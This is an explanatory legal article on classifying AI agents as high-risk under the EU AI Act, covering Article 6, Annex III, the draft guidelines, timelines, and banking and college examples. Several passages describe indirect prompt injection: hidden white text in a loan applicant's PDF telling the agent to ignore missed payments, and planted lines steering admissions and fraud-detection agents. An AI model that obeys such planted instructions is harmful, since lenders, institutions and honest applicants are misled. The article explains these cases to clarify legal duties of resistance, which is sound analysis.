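# AI agents under the EU AI Act: high-risk classification and resistance to manipulation through the environment

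## The AI Act, AI agents and manipulation through the environment

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages, with the last of the main ones due in August 2028. Much of it works like product safety law. Before a company may sell certain kinds of AI system in the Union, it must show that the system meets a list of requirements, and it must keep monitoring the system afterwards. The longest list applies to systems the Act classes as "high-risk".

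Companies and public bodies have begun to hand work to AI agents, AI systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on it, for example by calling software tools. Anyone who writes a web page, email or document that an agent reads can try to steer it. The provider of a high-risk system has to prove, among other things, that it resists such attacks, so it matters whether a given agent is high-risk.

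### Four levels of risk, two routes to "high-risk"

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sorts AI systems into four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to detailed duties under Chapter III of the Act. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes almost no duties on other systems. A system's level depends mainly on its use rather than its technology. The same language model can be used in a spam filter and a credit-scoring tool, but only the credit-scoring tool could count as high-risk. The levels can also overlap, since a high-risk agent that talks to customers has transparency duties too.

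A system can become high-risk by two routes. Under Article 6(1), read with Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or toy, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is a part whose function is safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. Article 6(2), read with Annex III, covers stand-alone systems. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does only narrow, preparatory or checking tasks.

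Annex I has two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, and each sector's own legislation is to introduce the high-risk requirements. In July 2026 the legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the maker of an AI-controlled industrial machine will mostly follow the Machinery Regulation instead.

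### Models, systems and agents

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, describes the law as treating systems "according to the risks they pose" and models according to their capabilities. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input what to produce, such as a forecast, text, recommendation or decision, and whose output "can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. A model becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Only systems can be high-risk. A separate chapter covers models and sets extra duties for the most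 capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk".

Neither definition mentions agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, the Commission acknowledges that people use the term "agent" inconsistently. It says they broadly agree, however, that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and then execute actions that may affect that environment. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The two definitions therefore cover agents between them, and the rules for both systems and models apply.

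This argument about coverage is convincing. An agent's call to a payment tool is an output that influences a virtual environment, and the definition in Article 3(1) does not depend on whether a person reviews each step. But the argument does not show that requirements drafted largely with scoring and prediction tools in mind suit software that chooses its own next action. The European Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary" and says it may still develop strategies for the risks of agents. It also notes that autonomy and tool use can be considered when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk.

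*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, has since added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the law. Its new Annex XIV sets out codes for the outside bodies that assess conformity, and lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies". A body that wants to assess agents can apply for that code, but the code creates no duties for the agents' providers.

### A loan application with a hidden sentence

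Suppose a lender uses an agent to process loan applications. The agent extracts income and missed payments from each applicant's bank statements, queries a credit register and writes a creditworthiness score into the lender's records. One applicant adds a line of white text on a white background to the PDF of a bank statement. The line states that the lender has already verified the income, and tells the reader to disregard missed payments and rate the applicant as low-risk. A clerk would not see the line, but the agent's language model receives it in the same stream of text as its legitimate instructions and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from evidence. If the model follows the line, the lender makes a loan it would otherwise have refused, even though nobody has broken into a computer.

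The bank statement is part of the agent's environment, which here means everything the agent reads or senses while working that neither its provider nor its user wrote. Environmental manipulation means placing or altering content in that environment so that the agent acts against the interests of those it serves. The applicant's trick is also an indirect prompt injection, in which the planted content contains instructions that the agent follows. If the applicant had only forged the income figure, the manipulation would have worked without any instruction. Attackers can also use other channels, such as the outputs of software tools and sensor data.

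In the loan example, a person manipulates the AI system. The relevant rules are among the requirements for high-risk systems. Recital 37 of the European Union's amending regulation lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that those requirements address, along with bias and poor accuracy. Article 5 of the Act bans certain AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The European Commission singles out those bans as particularly relevant to agents, but they do not cover manipulation of the AI system itself.

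### Who answers for the agent

The Act places most of its high-risk duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a software firm sold the loan agent to the lender, the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built the agent for its own use is both. The company that trained the underlying language model is the provider of that model, and its duties are in the chapter on models. The applicant who planted the sentence has no duties under the Act.

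Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers who place AI systems or models on the Union market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up version of the law).

Few providers make every part of an agent themselves, so they depend on what their suppliers will disclose. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model, tool or service inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment introduced fines for breaching this duty.

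Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk depends heavily on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a clause excluding high-risk uses will not help a provider whose marketing promotes them.

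Under Article 25(1), anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. The third case covers a lender that buys a general office agent and uses it to score borrowers. The lender takes on the provider's duties for that system, and the original provider must cooperate by supplying documentation and technical access, unless the original provider clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

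National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has exclusive competence where the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The law firm Cooley points out that even then, national authorities keep the lead in some sectors, including law enforcement and financial institutions.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

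The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Recital 40 of that regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. According to the European Parliament timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

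| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; measures to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties (Article 50) |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition (non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material); marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
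| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

At the start of December 2026, the prohibitions, the duties for models and the transparency rules apply to agents, but the high-risk regime does not. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. Until 2 December 2027, Chapter III does not require the lender in the example to make sure that its agent can withstand a hidden sentence, though other EU law may.

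### Systems already in use

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system released before the cut-off date only if the system undergoes significant changes in its design from that date on. The cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026, which the amendment has replaced.

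The exemption covers a type and model rather than each individual copy. If a vendor lawfully supplies a loan agent to one bank in November 2027, it may keep supplying the same type and model to other banks in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This rule is generous for a physical device with a fixed design, but it probably helps the provider of an agent less, since that provider may replace the underlying model, add tools or rewrite the standing instructions several times a year. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation refers in one place to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to "any significant change", without giving an example of either. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that calls for a new conformity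 assessment, and replacing an agent's underlying model could well qualify as one.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. This date was already in the Act before the amendment, in a paragraph about systems released before the cut-off, so Cooley seems to misread it in presenting it as a new, extended deadline for public-sector systems in general. On the better reading, a police force that started using an agent in 2026 has until August 2030, while one that takes delivery of a newly released agent in 2028 needs a compliant system from the first day. Under a separate rule in Article 111(1), AI components of the Union's own large-scale IT systems, such as the Schengen Information System that police and border guards consult, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were released before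 2 August 2027.

### The draft guidelines

Article 6(5) obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed this deadline and released a draft on 19 May. The Commission's consultation page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, invited comments until 23 July 2026. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. None appears to have been published by 5 December 2026, so any interpretation based on the draft guidelines is provisional.

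The final text could differ on points that matter for agents. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, describes complaints from business groups that the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. The draft also predates the amending regulation by seven weeks, and the regulation prevails where the two differ. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, as the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still be hard to ignore, because the Commission wrote them for market surveillance authorities as well as providers. They cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on how responsibility passes along the supply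 chain.

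## Deciding whether an agent is high-risk

A provider decides for itself whether its agent is high-risk. It must do so before release, and a market surveillance authority may check the answer later. The loan agent is an easy case, because Annex III lists the scoring of individual borrowers. Many agents are harder to place, since vendors sell them for many tasks at once and customers link several together. For a stand-alone agent, the rules come down to five questions, best taken in this order:

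1. Where does the system begin and end?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Does that purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If not, the agent is not high-risk and the test stops here.
4. Does the agent meet at least one of the four conditions of the Article 6(3) filter? If not, it is high-risk.
5. Does the agent profile people? If so, it is high-risk even if it meets a filter condition.

An agent that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, goes through Article 6(1) instead, where the filter is not available.

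The five questions don't cover how easily an outsider can manipulate the agent, so a document-sorting agent can be exempt even if it obeys every instruction planted in the documents. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk however well it is defended. Exemption removes all the duties in Chapter III, including the duty to withstand attacks, so a provider that wrongly treats its agent as exempt may never test it for manipulation.

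### Where the system begins and ends

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines treats several AI systems as one where their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", because a provider could otherwise divide a high-risk task into pieces that look harmless. The paragraph expressly covers agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A component that would pass the filter by itself then loses its exemption.

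Under paragraph 76, a component can avoid high-risk classification in two ways. A procedural or preparatory component can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence an individual case. A component that is separable, enters service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose is outside the classification. The word "feed" makes the first option narrow. An agent that fetches documents for a ranking agent supplies the material for the ranking, so its provider will struggle to argue that it is separable. An agent that sends the same receipt to every applicant should qualify for the exemption.

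This result makes sense for security because the retrieving agent is usually the one that opens web pages and attachments written by outsiders. If a provider could split it off, the duty to resist manipulation would cover the ranking agent but not the component that receives the planted text.

Paragraph 90 is hard to reconcile with this scheme. It repeats the rule on combined systems, then adds, as an alternative, that a system cannot use the filter if it is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude every component of a multi-agent system from the filter, even one that only converts file formats, and paragraph 76 would hardly apply to agents. The European Commission cites paragraph 72 here, which is about natural persons, but it almost certainly meant paragraph 75. In that case, the condition of a shared high-risk purpose applies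 here too. A provider that relies on this milder reading before the final version appears should record its reasons.

Article 6 has no rule for assessing several systems together and refers throughout to "an AI system". The Commission's approach is still plausible, because a group of agents that jointly produces a score also fits the Act's definition of an AI system. The classification is less clear when nobody has set up the group in advance. Some agents can find and call other companies' agents while they work. Paragraph 75 covers components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which may not include an agent that the system selected while running.

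### What the agent is for

An agent's intended purpose depends on the provider's own documents, and paragraph 12 of the draft covers agents presented as suitable for a broad range of uses. Suppose a vendor sells an agent that reads files, browses the web and fills in spreadsheets, and advertises it for any office task. A customer could use it to compare job applicants, which is an Annex III use. If the vendor's materials present the agent as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the agent can do.

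The relevant materials include contracts, usage policies, advertising, instructions and technical documentation. The limits on the agent's use have to be clear, concrete and the same in all of them, so a disclaimer that appears only in the terms of service does not help. Paragraph 12 is about descriptions rather than technical controls, but a control that stops the agent from scoring applicants would make it more believable that this use is excluded, as well as making the use harder.

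The high-risk requirements are hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. Article 8 requires compliance to be judged against the system's intended purpose, and Article 9(8) requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds suited to that purpose in advance and test the system against them. A vendor would probably struggle to choose an acceptable error rate for "any office task". Most vendors of broad agents will probably exclude the Annex III uses and perhaps sell a separate product for recruitment.

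According to Borak, business groups have complained that the draft would cover general-purpose AI, and the wording of the Act gives them some support. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the use that the provider has "specified", and a vendor that never mentions recruitment has not specified it. Foreseeability belongs to a separate definition, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13), and the European Commission accepts in paragraph 10 that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Article 25(1)(c) also deals with customers who turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, and it would rarely apply if nearly every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

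This objection has three reasonable replies. Article 3(12) counts sales materials and statements, so a vendor that advertises an agent for every task has arguably specified every task. In paragraph 12, foreseeability supports a finding that already rests on the vendor's broad presentation. Article 25(1)(c) still covers general-purpose agents whose vendors limited them properly. These replies work well against a vendor that advertises its agent for every task, but they are weaker against one that describes a few office tasks and doesn't mention recruitment. In that case, the Court of Justice could well find that the draft goes further than the Act.

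Vendors would be unwise to count on that. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines even though they are not binding. A consistent list of excluded uses also costs a vendor little beyond some lost sales.

### Whether Annex III lists the use

An agent that works in one of the eight areas is high-risk under Annex III only if it is put to a use the annex lists for that area. The list is closed unless the Commission amends it by delegated act. In education, for example, the listed uses are deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour. An agent that draws up a school's room timetable does none of these, so its provider can stop at the third question.

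Several of the listed uses concern only the evaluation of natural persons. The European Commission considers an agent to be covered if such evaluation is one of its intended uses, even if it also evaluates companies. The agent does not need to have been used that way yet, because the provider has to judge the intended use before release. Where Annex III refers to public authorities, it generally also covers private firms that do the work on their behalf.

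### The four filter conditions

An agent with a listed use can still be exempt from high-risk classification if it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission regards the conditions as exhaustive and wants them read narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must base the exemption on one of these conditions, not on a separate assessment of whether the agent is dangerous, and must bear in mind that the exemption is for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

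The first condition is that the agent performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that handles visa files could pass if it scans each file, converts it to text, sorts the items into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It would fail if it labelled documents as useful or less useful, hid some or suggested next steps, because it would then be making a value judgement about material that the official will rely on.

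The second condition covers an agent that improves the result of a completed human activity. For example, an agent meets it by correcting the grammar of a teacher's comments on an essay the teacher has already marked. An agent that re-marks the essay and substitutes its own grade does not meet it, because the European Commission allows only improvements that leave the legal and economic position of the people affected unchanged. The agent may also flag errors or contradictions in finished work. Providers should therefore be careful about letting such an agent edit the record, since an agent that can flag a mistaken grade can often change it too.

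The third condition covers agents that detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from those patterns. For example, after officials have finished checking who is eligible for a benefit, an agent might compare their decisions with earlier ones and report discrepancies for quality control. It can meet the condition if it proposes no outcomes on live cases and a person properly reviews its findings. An agent does not meet the condition if it derives criteria from the old decisions and uses them to propose a new assessment.

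The fourth condition covers tasks that prepare for an assessment. Recital 53 of the Act gives indexing, searching and linking as examples. An agent meets the condition if it gives a caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance, because the caseworker could use this general information in any similar case, but not if it reads the file and recommends an outcome. The European Commission considers the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final decision.

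People often ask agents for summaries, but the draft's discussion of the four conditions has no example of one. A summary of a statute is general information and should count as preparatory, but a summary of one applicant's file is more doubtful. The agent decides what to leave out, and an official who reads only the summary never sees the rest, which is close to the case of the visa agent that hides documents. A cautious provider would assume that such a summary does not qualify unless it follows a fixed form and the official also works from the full file.

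The conditions themselves may change. Articles 6(6) and 6(7) empower the Commission to add, modify or delete them by delegated act.

### When profiling rules out the filter

The Act uses the General Data Protection Regulation's definition of profiling. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. An AI system always processes data automatically, so in practice the provider only needs to check whether the data are personal and whether the agent evaluates anyone.

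Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement. The European Commission also does not regard it as profiling when customs officers use a system to assess a consignment's risk from its routing, description and payment method, because the system evaluates goods rather than a person.

The person profiled need not be the one the organisation is making a decision about. In another of the draft's examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. It could have met the third filter condition, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. This is in some tension with Recital 53, which gives detecting anomalies in a teacher's grading pattern as an example of a harmless use. The two are compatible only if the output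 concerns the grades and does not assess the teacher's performance. An agent that can write free text may assess the teacher anyway unless its output is firmly restricted.

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 6(3) removes the exemption where a system "performs profiling", whereas the test in paragraph 111 of the draft is whether the system is intended to evaluate people. This difference rarely matters for a conventional sorting program, which does what its designers intended. But an agent instructed only to file applications may add that one applicant "seems unreliable". Under the Act's wording, a provider whose agent regularly does this risks losing the exemption, regardless of its documentation. The provider would do well to check samples of the output before claiming the exemption.

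### Why a person in the loop does not change the answer

The European Commission states in paragraph 70 that an agent can be high-risk even if an employee approves everything it proposes. Classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and an agent that ranks job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter confirms each ranking. Article 14 requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if complying with that requirement took a system out of the category.

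Under paragraph 71, human involvement can still serve as evidence that the filter applies. If officials assess each file from the beginning and use the agent only to find documents, this helps show that its task is preparatory. The third condition requires proper human review. But the provider has to show that the agent's own task is limited, and adding an approval button to an agent that recommends outcomes does not show this.

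Autonomy is not part of the test either. An agent that acts for hours without supervision is not high-risk if Annex III does not list its use. However, when the Commission decides whether to add new uses to Annex III, Article 7(2)(d) requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it.

### When the customer becomes the provider

A customer can become a provider under Article 25(1)(c) by giving a general agent a high-risk purpose. Repurposing conventional software in this way would usually take a development project, but a company can repurpose an office agent in an afternoon by writing a paragraph of standing instructions, connecting the recruitment inbox and asking for a shortlist of candidates. The company need not change the model or the code, because the provision depends only on the change of purpose.

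It is less clear whether one employee who pastes in a few CVs against company policy has the same effect. A standing workflow seems to give the system a new intended purpose, but a single breach of policy looks more like misuse. The European Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 may settle how to distinguish the two.

Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so the vendor's description of its agent affects who has the provider's duties. If the vendor advertised its office agent for every task, the agent may already be high-risk under paragraph 12. The vendor is then the provider, and a company that uses the agent for recruitment is a deployer. If the vendor consistently excluded recruitment, the company becomes the provider. It is less clear who the provider is if the vendor advertised the agent broadly but wrongly treated it as not high-risk,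 because "classified" could mean the vendor's own decision or the correct legal answer. The vendor's mistake may therefore not protect the company from becoming the provider.

The European Union's revised Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help a new one, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. These would seem to include attacks that have already worked against the agent, which a company that has to prove resistance to manipulation will want to know about. But a vendor that clearly ruled out changing its agent into a high-risk system is exempt, so a customer that does so anyway takes on the provider's duties with no right to the vendor's help.

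A company that builds its own agent around a licensed language model is the provider from the start, so Article 25(1) does not apply to it.

### Recording and registering an exemption

A provider whose agent has no Annex III use does not have to file anything under Article 6. A provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment before release and register the agent in an EU database. These duties take effect with the rest of the Annex III regime.

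The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the agent's intended purpose, explain why the agent falls within Annex III, identify which filter condition it meets, and explain why it performs no profiling. National authorities can ask for the document at any time. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy advises that a classification that departs from the guidelines needs documented reasons, and this is particularly true for linked agents while the meaning of paragraph 90 remains unsettled.

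The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration of exempted systems, but the legislators kept it and shortened the form. The amending regulation deleted two of the nine items in Section B of Annex VIII: the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of Member States where the system is available. The provider still enters its contact details and those of any representative, the system's name, intended purpose and status, and the filter condition on which it relies. A bank or public body considering an exempted agent can therefore see which condition the provider has claimed but not why. The draft encourages buyers to check the database, and they should also ask the provider for its assessment.

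The provider must keep the entry up to date. This takes more attention for an agent than for a fixed program, because a new tool or revised instruction may add a task that the claimed condition does not cover. Under Article 80, authorities can re-examine the classification and order the provider to bring the system into compliance. They can also penalize the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

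A customer that repurposes a vendor's agent becomes its provider only if the new use makes the agent high-risk. If the new use is in Annex III but the filter exempts the agent from high-risk status, the customer is not clearly a provider, and the vendor may not know about the new use. It is then uncertain who must write the assessment, so the customer would be prudent to write one.

### Four linked agents in a college

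Suppose a college builds a system of four linked agents to answer questions about its courses. The first retrieves pages from the course catalogue, the second summarises them, the third ranks the summaries by relevance and the fourth drafts a reply. Annex III does not list this use, so the system is not high-risk and the college does not have to register it.

The college then connects the system to its admissions inbox, at first only for paperwork. The first agent retrieves each application. The second reduces it to a fixed form with the applicant's name, chosen course and list of attachments. The third sorts the forms by course and date, and the fourth drafts requests for missing documents. The system now supports admissions, so the college must rely on the filter for an exemption. The tasks resemble the European Commission's own examples of narrow procedural work, which include sorting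 applications by educational level and flagging incomplete forms, and none of the agents evaluates the applicants. On the milder reading of paragraph 90, the system is exempt once the college has documented and registered it.

Next, an admissions officer changes one instruction, asking the third agent to rank the applicants by suitability. This makes the whole system high-risk. The third agent now evaluates individuals from their personal data, which is profiling, and its ranking influences who gets in. The first two agents supply the material for that ranking and the fourth drafts letters based on it, so the college must bring all four into compliance.

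Other changes to the paperwork version would have these results:

| Change | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The second agent adds remarks such as "strong candidate" | High-risk | The summary now evaluates the applicant |
| The third agent sorts each applicant's documents by usefulness | Probably high-risk | This is a value judgement on material for the decision |
| The third agent ranks applicants, and an officer approves every decision | High-risk | Human review does not change the purpose |
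| The third agent ranks applicants but runs as a separate product | High-risk | Linked parts with one high-risk purpose count as one system |
| The third agent ranks applicants, while a separate agent sends everyone the same receipt | The receipt agent can stay exempt; the rest is high-risk | The receipt agent is separable and does not feed the ranking |

When the system answered questions about courses, the third agent was already ranking catalogue pages. The only change was that it began ranking people instead, and a college that reviews its classification only when it changes the software would have missed this.

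An applicant could also cause the situation in the first row of the table by hiding an instruction in an application that makes the paperwork version write "strong candidate". On the Commission's reading, this would probably not make the agent high-risk, because the college never intended it to evaluate anyone. In that case, Chapter III would not require the college to make the agent resist the instruction, even if an admissions officer read the remark and believed it.

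## Agents in banking, insurance and investment

Two entries in Annex III deal with private finance. Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. An agent that only moves money, trades shares or settles claims does none of these things, so these points do not make it high-risk, even if a planted instruction could make it lose a lot of money.

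### What financial firms use agents for

The clearest figures come from securities markets. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national supervisors surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025 for *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). The firms reported 836 uses of AI, 17% of which involved agents, meaning language models with access to tools such as code execution, the internet or trading. Most of the agents did internal work, and about one in ten ran without a human in the loop. Across all types of AI, firms reported only ten uses in algorithmic trading, three in high-frequency trading and two in robo-advice. ESMA saw no apparent high-risk uses, unsurprisingly, since neither point covers securities. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* reports that the supervisors asked each firm for at most three principal uses, so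 the survey probably missed minor ones.

According to the European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92% of EU banks were using AI in September 2025. In the same factsheet, 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, but this figure does not separate agents from ordinary chatbots. The most common uses included flagging suspicious activity, helping call-centre staff and guiding customers through digital services, but not credit scoring.

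The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, examined credit scoring in workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, but none used generative AI for either task, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). The banks cited generative AI's development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons for not using it in credit scoring, and relied on established machine-learning methods instead. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) warns against generalising from such a small sample, and the findings are based on the banks' own accounts. Still, a loan agent built on a language model was probably unusual at a large European bank in mid-2025.

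Insurers were also cautious. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, but most were still testing it. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, counts 84 of 957 uses as agentic. Of those, 49 were mainly customer-facing, such as chatbots and voicebots, and 35 were in the back office. Insurers expected wider use in claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years. If they are right, most underwriting agents will arrive after December 2027 and will not qualify for the exemption for systems already in use.

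Adoption has accelerated since those surveys, according to a February 2026 ECB speech that pointed to generative and agentic AI. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) tracks announcements by 50 banks, not all of them European. It classed 31% of new AI uses in the first quarter of 2026 as agentic, up from 15% in the previous quarter. Banks may announce agents long before they rely on them, so these figures are weak evidence of daily use.

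### Whose credit, and what it is for

Paragraph 296 of the draft guidelines defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe under a contract. A credit score represents creditworthiness and can be a number, a ranking or a label (paragraph 297). An agent that writes "low-risk" in a borrower's file has therefore produced a score, even if it never calculates a number.

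An agent that assesses companies from their balance sheets is outside point 5(b), as long as its intended uses do not include evaluating people's personal finances (paragraph 74).

It is less clear whether point 5(b) covers systems that score small businesses. Under paragraph 73, a sole trader is a natural person even in business dealings. Yet in the example below that paragraph, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside point 5(b) if it uses only business data. The example is hard to reconcile with the rule, because such owners generally owe business debts personally and the business accounts are evidence of whether they can pay.

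Another example excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a loan to their own company, on the grounds that the company is the main beneficiary. Point 5(b) does not mention beneficiaries, and an owner who guarantees the loan could lose their home if the company defaults. A bank that lends to small firms would be safer treating its agent as high-risk in both cases until the guidelines are final.

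The European Commission also limits point 5(b) to essential services. Paragraph 302 includes bank accounts, payment services, loans, mortgages and extensions of credit lines or card limits. Paragraph 304 excludes share purchases, margin trading, premium credit cards and special loans, such as those for travel. The word "essential" appears in the title of point 5 but not in point 5(b) itself, and Recital 58 refers broadly to access to financial resources. A court could therefore reject the exclusion of travel loans. Few lenders could rely on it anyway, because paragraph 305 requires the provider to show that its system is solely for non-essential services, and borrowers can spend an ordinary personal loan on a holiday or on rent.

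Pricing alone is outside point 5(b), so an agent can use another system's score to set an interest rate without becoming high-risk under that point. It becomes high-risk if it scores and prices in one integrated process (paragraph 300). Paragraph 75, the rule on linked systems, may make scoring and pricing difficult to separate. A pricing agent that receives every score automatically and returns an offer within seconds looks integrated, even if the bank bought it separately. The exclusion is easier to defend for a pricing product that uses scores from an independent credit agency.

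### Fraud detection and money laundering

The fraud exception in point 5(b) covers, for example, a tool that spots forged identity documents or bank statements. Fraud detection must be the system's main intended use (paragraph 307), so a loan agent cannot qualify merely by adding a forgery check. A lender may use a fraud detection tool's output in a credit assessment without making the tool itself high-risk (paragraph 308).

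The classification is less clear for an agent that mainly investigates fraud but also rates borrowers' ability to repay. Paragraph 307 suggests that the main purpose decides, whereas under paragraph 324 a single purpose within point 5(b) makes a system high-risk. Paragraph 324 concerns systems that also calculate banks' capital requirements, so it may not have been written with fraud tools in mind. A provider can avoid the question by limiting the agent to findings about fraud. Banks in the ECB workshops thought most of their fraud-detection systems were unlikely to be high-risk, and the draft largely supports that view.

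The exception for fraud detection covers agents that probably meet hostile content more often than most, because they read documents that people may have forged to deceive them. A forger might use a hidden line to tell the agent that the bank has already verified the document. Chapter III does not require the provider of such an agent to make it resist that line, but the provider of a high-risk loan agent that relies on the fraud-detection agent's findings should plan for them to be wrong.

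The fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering tools, but they are normally outside point 5(b) anyway because they do not assess creditworthiness (paragraph 309). They can become high-risk if they are functionally linked to a credit assessment and the provider intends them for both tasks. The Euro Banking Association's *Agentic AI in Embedded Finance* (2026), from an industry body rather than the regulator, proposes an agent that guides new customers through identity checks. The agent would be outside point 5(b) unless a bank also used it to decide who gets an overdraft.

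Such an agent does not fall under the law-enforcement entries either. Paragraph 81 gives the example of an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police, and the same reasoning should apply to a bank.

### Before and after the credit decision

An agent that helps people apply for a loan is outside point 5(b) if it takes no part in the formal assessment. It may explain terms and tell applicants how their answers could affect their chances of approval. This feedback comes close to estimating creditworthiness, but the European Commission accepts it because the agent is helping the applicant prepare. If the agent passed its estimate to the lender's scoring system, or turned away applicants it predicted would be rejected, it would be taking part in the assessment.

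An agent is not high-risk if a bank uses it after granting a loan solely to monitor its credit exposures, including early signs of default, for internal prudential purposes. If the bank also used the agent's warnings to decide who could have a higher card limit, the agent would be helping to make a new credit decision. The draft does not discuss cuts to existing limits, but a cautious bank would treat them the same way, since they also affect a person's access to credit.

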